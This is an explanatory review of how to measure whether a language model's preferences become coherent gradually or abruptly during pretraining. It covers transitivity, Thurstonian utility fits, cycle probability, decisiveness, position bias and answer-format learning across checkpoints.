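# Does preference coherence emerge gradually or abruptly during language model pretraining?

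## What is being asked: coherent preferences, and what counts as sudden

Preference coherence is the degree to which a language model's choices between described outcomes fit a single ordering, whatever that ordering is. Researchers measure it by asking a model many questions such as "which of these two would you prefer?" and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models such questions about 500 varied outcomes, including receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and found that more capable models gave more coherent answers. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether coherence develops slowly or within a short stretch as a single model trains. No published study seems to follow coherence closely through a training run.

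A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, and each adjustment is called a step. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and anyone who has a checkpoint can query the model as it was at that step. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) examines open models including OLMo-2-1B,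 which is available as a base model and after each of these later stages.

### When choices form an ordering

Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if a chooser who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes and equal numbers for ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem that, for a finite set of outcomes, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

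Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a train ticket, and the parrot over the ticket. Assigning 3 to the parrot, 2 to the bicycle and 1 to the ticket reproduces all three choices, since the model always chooses the outcome with the higher number. If the model instead chose the ticket over the parrot, its choices would form a loop. No three numbers could reproduce them, because the parrot's number would have to exceed the bicycle's, the bicycle's would have to exceed the ticket's, and the ticket's would have to exceed the parrot's. Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight patterns, of which six are orderings and two are loops, so a model that answered each question by flipping a fair coin would produce a loop a quarter of the time.

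The two conditions are enough because they let us construct utilities by counting. Let each outcome's utility be the number of outcomes in the set that it ranks at least as high as, including itself. If the parrot ranks at least as high as the bicycle, then by transitivity it also ranks at least as high as everything the bicycle does, so its count is at least as large. If the parrot ranks strictly higher, its count is larger, because it includes the parrot and the bicycle's does not. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases, so the counts work as utilities. In the loop, every outcome has a count of two, so the counts can't represent the preferences between them.

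Only the order of such numbers carries information. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* gives an example with three snacks, in which utilities of 3, 2 and 1 explain the same choices as 100,000, −1 and −2, so the choices don't show how much better the first snack is.

Language models satisfy completeness almost automatically. The prompt that Mazeika and colleagues used tells the model to respond with only "A" or "B", and a model that must always pick one has complete preferences in a thin sense, even if it picks at random. They therefore use decisiveness, roughly how far the model's choices are from 50:50, as a stand-in for completeness. They concede that decisive choices might still be arranged at random, so the case for coherence depends mostly on transitivity.

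The classic argument against looping preferences is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. After three swaps, she has her original stamp back and has lost 30 cents. Critics have questioned the assumption that there is always some sum she would pay, however much she has already paid. Loops can also result from reasoned choices. Someone who compares one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and a third on looks might form a loop without ever choosing at random. A model's answers could also depend on a different feature in each pair, so a high rate of loops does not prove that its choices are noise.

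Coherent preferences need not be good. A model that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would be perfectly transitive, and so would one that ranked outcomes by how much suffering they cause. Coherence also doesn't show that the model wants anything. According to Dean's notes, the theorem should not be over-interpreted, because choices that fit a utility function do not establish that the chooser is maximising one. Mazeika and colleagues, however, conclude that value systems have emerged in models "in a meaningful sense". That conclusion needs support from outside the pairwise choices, and they offer some, such as the finding that the largest models' free-form answers name the highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Elicited preferences, the choices a model makes when asked, can be coherent whether or not one accepts that conclusion.

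### Across sizes, across steps, across stages

The question of whether coherence emerges gradually or abruptly during pretraining concerns only how one model changes over the steps of a single run. Discussions of emergence tend to confuse this with two largely unrelated comparisons. One is between small and large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and its curves plot the performance of different models. The other is between a base model and the assistant that post-training makes from it.

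The term "training compute" adds to the confusion because it can label the horizontal axis both for a family of models and for a single run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* shows similar-looking curves for compute and parameter count because most developers had increased the two together. Within a single run, the parameter count stays fixed as compute increases.

Comparing finished models of different sizes also can't establish whether coherence emerges gradually or abruptly during training. Suppose coherence appears abruptly at 500 billion tokens in models of every size, and every developer trains on several trillion. A comparison of finished models would show no jump. Or suppose coherence grows slowly in every run but much faster in big models. Two neighbouring sizes could then differ sharply at the end of training, even though neither changed suddenly during it. *From Approximation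 to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats training time as a separate axis from scale.

The line between pretraining and post-training is blurry. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Olmo 3 base models go through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on specialised data, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they can handle. The developers included instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the models for post-training. Because midtraining takes up less than 2% of the tokens, even a steady rise in coherence during that stage would look like a sudden jump near the end of a plot of the whole run, and the new data would be the obvious explanation.

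### What "sudden" can mean

Each training step changes the weights only a little, so "sudden" always means fast compared with something else. The usual term, "phase transition", does not help much because it covers any abrupt change in a behaviour or a metric, as *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes.

The plainest meaning is a large difference between two adjacent checkpoints. This depends on how often the developers saved. If checkpoints lie 100 billion tokens apart, a rise that took 80 billion tokens can fall inside one gap and look instantaneous. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, make the spacing explicit. For a metric f they place the break at the step t that maximises

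[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the point where the metric speeds up most between the Δ steps before t and the Δ steps after it. A gentle curve has such a point too. Finding it tells a researcher where to look, and whether the bend is sharp enough to deserve a name remains to be argued.

"Sudden" can also mean that a plotted curve has a steep stretch, but whether it does can depend entirely on the scale of the horizontal axis. Imagine a run of 1,000 billion tokens in which the chance that preferences among three random outcomes form a loop falls in a straight line from 25% to 5%. At 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 billion tokens the chance is 20, 15, 10 and 5%, which looks gradual. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal distance multiplies the tokens by ten, the values at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion tokens are 24.98, 24.8, 23 and 5%, so the curve is nearly flat for most of the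 plot and then drops steeply. If the chance instead fell by five points with every tenfold increase in tokens, from 25% at 0.1 billion, the logarithmic plot would show a straight line, while on a linear axis half of the fall would happen within the first 1% of the run.

Wei defends the logarithmic axis in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* because developers scale models by multiples (the PaLM models went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters). He adds that one published jump, between 7 and 13 billion parameters, is still visible on a linear axis. This is a fair defence for model sizes, but it is weaker for a single training run, where the token count grows by steady increments. It is safer to require that a bend remain visible when the axis is changed. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they replaced training steps with the overall size of the weights and found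 that their transitions remained.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition on a linear axis. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare, character by character, and report a transition at the point where fragments of letters give way to whole words. But it came early in training, where a curve that is smooth on a logarithmic axis looks steepest on a linear one. The result is also weak evidence because it comes from a single, very small model.

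"Sudden" can also describe changes inside the network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that behaviour and internal mechanism need not change together or equally sharply. Their example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples, performs near chance on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly gets them right. The mechanism behind the correct answers grows gradually while performance is still near chance. By contrast, in models that learn by filling in blanked-out words, Chen and colleagues saw attention to grammatically related words form abruptly, and scores on a grammar test turned upward shortly afterwards. Either pattern is conceivable for preferences. Choices might become coherent quickly after a representation of how outcomes compare has built up slowly, or that representation might form quickly but be only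 faintly visible in noisy answers.

### Bursts of learning or artefacts of the score

On one view, learning happens in bursts. A smooth overall loss curve (loss is the prediction error that training reduces) is not evidence against this, because many small bursts at different times add up to a smooth curve. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in the loss of individual tokens, which tends to drop within a limited stretch of training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) likewise finds that averaging over all the data conceals most breakthroughs. An experiment by Chen and colleagues also supports this view. When they suppressed the grammatical attention pattern throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities that normally follow it failed to emerge, and the choice of score cannot explain that result. Preference coherence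 could plausibly emerge in such a burst, because thousands of comparisons could depend on one shared ingredient. If a model came to place outcomes on a common scale, many of its choices might become consistent at about the same time, though nobody has shown that this happens.

The rival view is that apparent jumps come from the way models are scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this for model size, on the grounds that sharp curves become smooth when the same outputs are scored differently. The argument can also be applied to preferences. If a model's probability of choosing the parrot over the bicycle rises from 49% to 51%, and the researcher records only the likelier answer, the recorded choice flips. In a set of 500 outcomes, that pair belongs to 498 triples, and some of them change from loops to orderings, or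 the reverse, although the model has hardly changed. Defenders of this view hold that the underlying probabilities improve steadily and predictably, and that the jump appears because each probability is rounded to a single answer.

Some jumps can come from the scoring and others from changes in what the model has learned. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) attributes apparent thresholds to nonlinear scoring, but it attributes changes in the learned solution to the dynamics of optimisation. Barez and colleagues judge that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Internal structure can also develop gradually, as *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found when it tracked how language models come to represent numbers. That structure grew smoothly from the start of training. General facts about learning therefore do not settle whether preferences become coherent gradually or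 abruptly, which has to be measured directly.

### Why it matters for comparing values

Suppose a developer fits a utility function to a model's choices at 1 trillion tokens and again at 5 trillion, and finds that many outcomes have changed rank. This shows a change in preferences only if the choices were already coherent at the earlier checkpoint. If coherence emerged in between, the earlier ranking was largely a fit to noise, and the model had no settled preferences to change. Work that moves material between checkpoints has the same problem. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) grafts beliefs from one checkpoint to another, and includes a measurement of preference coherence based on 12,500 comparisons among 500 items.

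The pace of emergence also affects forecasting. If coherence grows gradually, developers can partly predict from a checkpoint in the middle of the run what the finished base model will choose. Barez and colleagues point out that when a capability can appear after a small amount of further training, tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. If an ordering of outcomes can appear that quickly, a developer who found no consistent values halfway through would have little reason to expect none at the end.

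## Measuring coherence at a single checkpoint

To measure how coherent a model's preferences are at one checkpoint, a researcher can use the procedure that Mazeika and colleagues designed for finished models. It starts with 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence. Some are small and personal ("You receive a kayak"), some concern public affairs (a US government shutdown), and a few are catastrophic (an asteroid devastating the Earth). The mix affects every coherence score. Almost any model that understands the sentences will rank the kayak above the asteroid, so a list with many pairs like this, where the preference is obvious, makes a model look more coherent than a list of pairs that are hard to rank.

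The sentences also don't describe the current state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that already believes a cure for cancer exists may place little value on news of one. A model learns a lot about the world during pretraining, so an outcome's rank could change between two checkpoints because the model's beliefs changed, even if it still values the same things.

### From answers to probabilities

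Each prompt presents two outcomes as options A and B, with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to answer with a single letter. This is a forced choice, because the model cannot answer that it has no preference. A model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so its answer to the same question can vary. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask about every pair 20 times, 10 times in each order. If the model picks one outcome 14 times, its estimated probability of preferring that outcome is 70%. Using both orders cancels position bias (a tendency to choose an option for its place or letter), since a model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome 50% of the time.

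Twenty answers give only a rough estimate. If you flip a fair coin 20 times, the more common side comes up 58.8% of the time on average, not 50%. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a chooser that answers at random and found an average confidence (the share of answers that went to the more frequent choice) of 58.7%. An early checkpoint with an average confidence of 59% would therefore be at chance.

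If a model's weights are public, researchers can read the probabilities of its answers directly instead of sampling. Before producing a token, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) read the probabilities of the answer letters for open models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a study of how twelve models trade risk against return. They point out that the conversion rule is equivalent to a standard economic model of choice, in which each option's utility is its logit plus random noise, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of noise. If the logit for "A" exceeds the logit for "B" by 1, the model chooses "A" over "B" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. Comparisons between checkpoints have to use the same temperature,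 or the later model may look more decisive only because of the setting.

Direct reading can also mislead, because the two letters may hold only a small share of the total probability, and rescaling them to add up to 100% hides this. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which measured beliefs, the two expected answers together typically held less than 5% of Qwen3-14B's probability on four of the seven question wordings. Sampling whole replies and having another model classify them gave similar results (a correlation of 0.974 across conditions). This gives direct reading some support, but only for models that have already gone through post-training. Buchanan and Foster treat the share of probability on the permitted letters as a measure of completeness. It would make sense to report that share next to any coherence score for a base model.

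### Which pairs to ask about

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers. Mazeika and colleagues ask about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total. They start with a random set in which each outcome appears in two pairs, and fit initial utilities. They then add pairs in batches of up to 500, refitting the utilities after each batch. They favour pairs whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far and have similar fitted utilities, because comparing outcomes that are close together helps more in ranking them than comparing outcomes that are far apart.

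This saves a great deal of computing, but the questions now depend on earlier answers, so two checkpoints will get different questions. The questions are also unusually hard. For both reasons, the scores should come from a separate set of pairs. Mazeika and colleagues use random pairs, and a study of a whole training run could use the same random set at every checkpoint.

### The Thurstonian utility model

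If a model's choices were perfectly consistent, counting would be enough to produce utilities. Since real choices are noisy, Mazeika and colleagues use a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as something that varies from one question to the next around a stable average:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

Here o is an outcome, U(o) is its utility on one occasion, and N stands for the normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean μ(o) is the outcome's average utility, and the standard deviation σ(o) is the typical size of the variation around it. The chooser picks x over y whenever U(x) happens to be higher than U(y). Mazeika and colleagues assume that the two utilities vary independently, in which case their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The chance that the difference is positive is

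P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Two outcomes with equal means give Φ(0), which is 50%. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, the same gap gives only 59%.

To fit the model, a computer starts from arbitrary values for the means and standard deviations, compares the predicted probabilities with the observed ones, and adjusts the values to bring them closer. A common criterion is maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the sum of

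p log P + (1 − p) log(1 − P)

over all the pairs as large as possible, where p is the observed share of choices for x and P is the predicted share. The resulting utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all the means and standard deviations together. A utility of 2 at one checkpoint therefore need not mean the same thing as a utility of 2 at another.

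The fitting produces utilities for any set of choices, even random ones. With 1,000 parameters (a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome) and 8,965 pairs, it will also fit some noise. The utilities therefore need to be tested on pairs left out of the fit. For each of these pairs, Mazeika and colleagues check whether the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean, and they call the proportion of matches utility model accuracy. Their random chooser scored 50.3%, and GPT-4o scored 92.0%.

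Accuracy doesn't show why the remaining predictions fail. Some of the 8% that fail for GPT-4o could be near-ties, where the majority of 20 answers is partly luck, and some could be true preference loops.

### Cycle probability and decisiveness

Cycle probability measures loops directly. Take three outcomes a, b and c. Let q be the probability that the model chooses a over b, r the probability that it chooses b over c, and s the probability that it chooses c over a. If we draw one answer for each pair, the chance that the three answers form a loop is

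qrs + (1 − q)(1 − r)(1 − s)

The first product is the chance of choosing a over b, b over c and c over a, and the second is the chance of the same loop in reverse. For coin flips, each product is 1/8, so their sum is again the 25% chance level. A model can do worse than chance. If it always chose a over b, b over c and c over a, it would score 100%. A rate clearly above 25% therefore suggests that something systematic is producing loops.

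The chance level in a real study may not be exactly 25%. Mazeika and colleagues report a log cycle probability of −0.484 for their random chooser. A probability of 25% would be −0.602 in base 10 or −1.386 in natural logarithms, so their calculation must differ in some way from the one that gives 25%. It is safer to run a simulated coin-flipper through the same code as the model and compare the two.

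The choice of triples matters even more. Mazeika and colleagues sample them at random, whereas *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses 1,000 triples of outcomes that are neighbours in the fitted ranking. Choices between neighbours are close by construction. Suppose a model prefers a to b 55% of the time, b to c 55% of the time, and a to c 60% of the time. These preferences fit a single ordering, yet the formula gives a cycle probability of 24%. A rate near 25% for neighbouring triples is therefore weak evidence about the ranking as a whole, and the two studies' cycle rates aren't comparable.

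Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, and ranges from 0 if every choice is 50:50 to 1 if every choice is certain. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* takes the measure from *your model organisms might be fried* (2026), a LessWrong post, and multiplies it by 100. On this scale, Qwen3-14B scores 65.3. The average covers the fitted probabilities for all 124,750 pairs, the great majority of which the model was never asked about. The study fixes σ at 1 for every outcome and estimates only the means, using 12,500 comparisons gathered in five adaptive rounds with five partners per outcome in each. It randomises which outcome comes first instead of asking about each pair in both orders, so a preference for one letter adds noise to individual comparisons. Its error bars come from resampling the outcomes, and the study states that they don't correct for order effects or cover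 variation between training runs.

Because the fitted probabilities come from a single scale, they can never form a loop themselves. A low decisiveness score might mean that the model is indifferent, or that it has strong preferences that no single scale can fit. Decisiveness also depends on how strong the preferences are, and Buchanan and Foster found that this strength was unstable in their portfolio questions, although the order of preferences was fairly stable. Moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one asset to another.

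### A worked example

Suppose two language models answer 20 questions about each pairing of a parrot, a bicycle and a train ticket. Their answers match on two pairings and differ on the third. The table also shows the probabilities from the best-fitting Thurstonian model with every σ fixed at 1.

| Pair | Consistent model: choices for the first | Fitted | Looping model: choices for the first | Fitted |
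|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot or bicycle | 14 of 20 | 69% | 14 of 20 | 40% |
| Bicycle or ticket | 16 of 20 | 79% | 16 of 20 | 50% |
| Parrot or ticket | 18 of 20 | 91% | 2 of 20 | 40% |

For the consistent model, a 70% preference for the parrot over the bicycle corresponds to a utility gap of 0.74, and an 80% preference for the bicycle over the ticket corresponds to a gap of 1.19. These add up to a gap of 1.93 between the parrot and the ticket, but the observed 90% preference for the parrot over the ticket corresponds to 1.81. No three utilities can match all three gaps exactly, so the fitted utilities approximate them. With the ticket's utility set to 0, the bicycle gets 1.15 and the parrot 1.86, and each fitted probability is within about a percentage point of the observed one.

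The cycle probability is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 11%. The majority choices form a consistent ordering, so this 11% comes entirely from noise in individual answers. Decisiveness is the average of 0.38, 0.59 and 0.81, which is 0.59.

The looping model prefers the parrot to the bicycle, the bicycle to the ticket and the ticket to the parrot. Its cycle probability is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 51%, about twice the chance level. The best single scale gives the bicycle and the ticket almost the same utility and puts the parrot 0.36 below them. Fitted decisiveness falls to 0.13, which looks like near-indifference, but |2P − 1| computed from the raw counts is 0.60 for both models. A large gap between raw and fitted decisiveness is a sign that one scale doesn't describe the choices.

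We can also detect the loop by predicting a pair we left out of the fit. If we fit utilities to only the first two pairs, we get the same utilities for both models, and they predict that the parrot will beat the ticket 91% of the time. This is almost exactly right for the consistent model and badly wrong for the looping one.

### Looking for utilities inside the network

A linear probe uses the model's hidden states, whereas all the measures above depend on its answers. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent a text at each layer of the network. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Mazeika and colleagues trained a probe to output the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the hidden state for that outcome. They then put these values into the Thurstonian formula and checked how well it reproduced the model's choices. The probe did little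 better than chance in small models, but in larger ones it was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

A probe is easy to overfit. Hidden states can contain thousands of numbers, and a weighted sum of that many numbers can match almost any 500 utilities exactly, so only the probe's performance on outcomes outside its training data counts. Mazeika and colleagues also report the best result across layers, which may be partly luck when there are dozens of layers to choose from. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network might represent how pleasant a sentence sounds, for example, without using that representation to choose. A researcher could test whether the network uses it by shifting the hidden state in the direction the probe has found and checking whether the choices change.

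If an early checkpoint's choices are mostly noise, the utilities fitted to them will be too, and a probe trained to predict those utilities will fail whatever the hidden states contain. An alternative is to train a probe on the early hidden states to predict the final checkpoint's utilities. Success would suggest that the hidden states already contained features that predict the final ordering before the model's answers reflected it.

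### More than one ordering

The Thurstonian model assumes a single ordering with noise around it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that a model may contain several orderings and answer from a different one each time. Suppose it uses three orderings equally often: parrot > bicycle > ticket, bicycle > ticket > parrot, and ticket > parrot > bicycle. Each ordering is transitive, but the combined choices form a loop because the parrot beats the bicycle in two of the three orderings, the bicycle beats the ticket in two, and the ticket beats the parrot in two. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with orderings in place of voters.

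Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. Two sets called for judgement (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit), and two had factual answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). They used four wordings of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the items with random letters.

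They first tested a consequence of the one-ordering view. If every item has a fixed score and the noise is the same for all items, a model that chooses the parrot over the bicycle 70% of the time and the bicycle over the ticket 80% of the time should choose the parrot over the ticket at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than sampling error could explain, even with the wording and order held constant. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

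Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can account for the choices, and they say this challenges the model of Mazeika and colleagues, among others. That goes a little too far, because that model gives each outcome its own σ. For example, three outcomes could have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The first would beat the second 92% of the time and the second would beat the third 58% of the time, but the first would beat the third only 65% of the time. These choices break the rule even though they come from a single ordering. The test does count against the version with a fixed σ, which *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses for its decisiveness scores. Full loops like the one with the athlete are a problem for both versions.

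In the second test, Chawla and colleagues measured how well a mixture of orderings predicts held-out choices. The mixture had up to five orderings, each with its own weight and its own probability of answering at random. They split the pairs into five groups, fitted the mixture to four, predicted the choices in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. Chawla and colleagues plot the improvement in squared error without stating its size, so it's hard to tell how much accuracy a researcher loses by assuming one ordering. They also compare the mixture only with single orderings that have equal noise for every item, so some of the gain might disappear against a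 model with a separate σ for each item.

A model that needs several orderings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three orderings for city populations. Two of them placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the one with the most weight placed it 41st, which looks like confusion about Denver. Multiple orderings also don't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ordering for half-lives, yet it broke the rule about 70% and 80% preferences more severely there than GPT-OSS 20B, which needed two.

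If a model can hold several preference orderings, a rise in measured coherence during training may reflect only a change in how often it uses each one. Suppose a checkpoint answers from one ordering half the time and from its exact reverse the other half. Every choice then splits 50:50, the cycle probability is 25%, decisiveness is 0, and the model looks the same as one that chooses at random. If the first ordering's share later grows to 90%, the cycle probability falls to 9% and decisiveness rises to 0.8. All the standard measures would show coherence emerging, even though both orderings were perfectly consistent from the start.

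## Checking that the model can answer the question

An early checkpoint can fail a test of preference coherence even if its preferences are already coherent. The prompt that Mazeika and colleagues use asks for a single letter, so the model must do more than compare the outcomes. It must answer with a letter, whereas a base model might continue the prompt with a third option or a new question. It must also connect the outcome it favours with the letter beside it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) calls this ability symbol binding, a term taken from Robinson and Wingate. A model that favours the kayak but can't connect it with "B" will give answers that look random.

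Even a finished model, Llama 3.1 70B, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two answer letters in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions. Some tokenizers have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space before it. Buchanan and Foster add the two probabilities. Counting only one may underestimate how often the model follows the instruction to answer with a letter.

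### When models learn to answer with letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test that requires little more than symbol binding. In one item, they tell the model that corn is yellow, ask what colour corn is, and list yellow, grey, blue and pink beside the letters A to D. Every fully trained model they tested could produce the colour word itself without error. They put the correct colour in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always gives the same letter scores 25%, no better than guessing.

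They ran this test, with three worked examples in the prompt, on checkpoints of the base model Olmo 0724 7B. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of a run of about 652,000 steps, so the model learned to report an answer by letter over a span of about 3% of the run.

The gaps between the letters' scores kept widening after that. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model ranked the letters well enough for high accuracy, but the margins were small, and the correct letter got nearly all the probability only after much longer training. Decisiveness depends on these margins, so it could keep rising for hundreds of thousands of steps simply because the model was becoming more confident about which letter to give.

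Models learn this at very different points in training. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) followed OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and found that its letter answers stayed at chance until around 400 billion tokens. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that OLMoE-1B-7B's score began to rise at around 1 trillion tokens. *Fine-Tune on the Format First* (Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, 2025) found that OLMo-1B had still not learned the format after its full trillion tokens. Its final checkpoint scored 48% on a two-option version of the colour test.

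The problem persists in recent small models. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) leaves letter-format MMLU out of its main results because all its 1-billion-parameter models scored at chance. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, since StableLM2-1.6B scored above chance on MMLU with letters in Gu and colleagues' comparison, and higher than it did without them. Researchers can't assume from token count or model size alone that a checkpoint can use the format.

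### Position bias

A model that cannot match the answer letters to the options still has to answer, and it may keep giving the same letter. The effect on the coherence scores depends on how the researcher orders the options.

If the researcher asks about each pair in both orders and averages the answers, a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent between all outcomes, with a decisiveness of 0. If the researcher instead asks about each pair once, in a random order, the outcome listed first always wins. Each answer looks firm, but the winner is random, so about 25% of triples form loops and the model looks random. A fixed order would be worse, because the outcome that comes earlier in the researcher's list would always be option A and always win, making the model look perfectly transitive.

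The order of the options can affect finished models' answers too. In an online discussion of Mazeika and colleagues' paper, a commenter asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a person from terminal illness and receiving $30. With the money listed first, the model chose saving the person with a probability of 99.999%. With the person listed first, it chose the money 68% of the time. In both cases, it leaned towards the second option (B). Averaging the two orders gives a 66% preference for saving the person, which doesn't match the answers in either order.

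The paper's first author replied that order effects are a way for models to represent indifference when forced to choose, much as a person with no preference might always pick "A". On this view, averaging over both orders is the right treatment, and the commenter agreed that the argument made sense. The author also could not reproduce the preference for the money, and found that the model chose the person more than 95% of the time. When the commenter tried again, identical prompts sometimes gave about 60:40 for the money and sometimes about 90:10 for the person, so the exact figures are unreliable.

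Buchanan and Foster's data allow a better test of the indifference explanation. They first offered models a choice between two identical portfolios. All but one of the seven open-weight models favoured the first option, some of them slightly and some almost totally. Llama 3.1 8B split its probability roughly 58 to 42 on average, while Qwen3-14B put more than 99.9% on one letter. They then counted how often a model picked the same position after they swapped two different portfolios:

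- When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons.
- When a higher return came with a higher risk, it happened 14% of the time.
- When the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated utility, it happened 42% of the time.

This is roughly what the indifference explanation predicts. But Buchanan and Foster overstate the case in their main text when they write that the models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical. Their appendix shows that position decides one in seven real trade-offs.

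If a checkpoint couldn't match the answer letters to the options, the order of the options would decide the obvious choices as often as the close ones. Including some pairs with an obvious answer can therefore help a researcher distinguish indifference from a failure to understand the format.

Logits, when available, allow a better correction than averaging probabilities. Suppose the logit for "A" exceeds the logit for "B" by v + α when outcome x comes first, and by −v + α when x comes second. Here v is the strength of the preference for x and α is the bias towards "A". Subtracting the second gap from the first and halving the result gives v. Buchanan and Foster use this method.

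If v is 1 and α is 5, the model chooses x 99.8% of the time when x is first and 1.8% of the time when it is second. The average is 50.8%, which looks like indifference, but a v of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference for x. The method assumes that the bias is equally strong in both orders. It also needs the logits, because 20 sampled answers from this model would nearly all be "A" and would give almost no information about v.

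### When answering skill looks like coherence

Suppose a model has fixed, well-separated utilities for three outcomes throughout training. In the Thurstonian model, let it choose the better of two neighbouring outcomes 97.7% of the time, and the best over the worst 99.997% of the time. The only thing that changes is its ability to answer. With probability b it answers on the content of the options, and otherwise it picks a letter at random. A choice that it would make with probability P if it always answered on content then appears with probability

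bP + (1 − b)/2

At b = 0.5, the model chooses correctly between each pair of neighbouring options 73.9% of the time and between the best and worst options 75% of the time. The probability of a loop is 0.739 × 0.739 × 0.25 + 0.261 × 0.261 × 0.75, or about 19%. The table gives the results for other values of b, along with the accuracy the same model would have on a two-option factual question whose answer it knows.

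| b | Factual accuracy | Decisiveness | Cycle probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.48 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.87 | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.97 | 0.05% |

If b rose from 0 to 1 as quickly as Olmo 0724 7B learned the colour test, the cycle probability would fall from 25% to almost zero within 20,000 steps. A researcher who looked only at the preference questions would report that coherence had emerged abruptly, even though the utilities had not changed. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Olmo run, and the colour test had four options and worked examples, which the usual preference prompt does not. But if coherence jumps, a sudden improvement in the model's ability to answer the question is the first explanation to rule out.

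The factual accuracy in the table can also be used to correct the observed probability. If the model answers a fraction a of the easy factual questions correctly, then b = 2a − 1, and the researcher can recover P by subtracting (1 − b)/2 from the observed probability and dividing by b. Dividing by b also magnifies the sampling error. A probability estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, which becomes 22 points at b = 0.5 and 110 points at b = 0.1. The correction is therefore useful once the model mostly understands the format, but it can't recover the preferences of a checkpoint that barely understands it.

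### Factual questions in the same format

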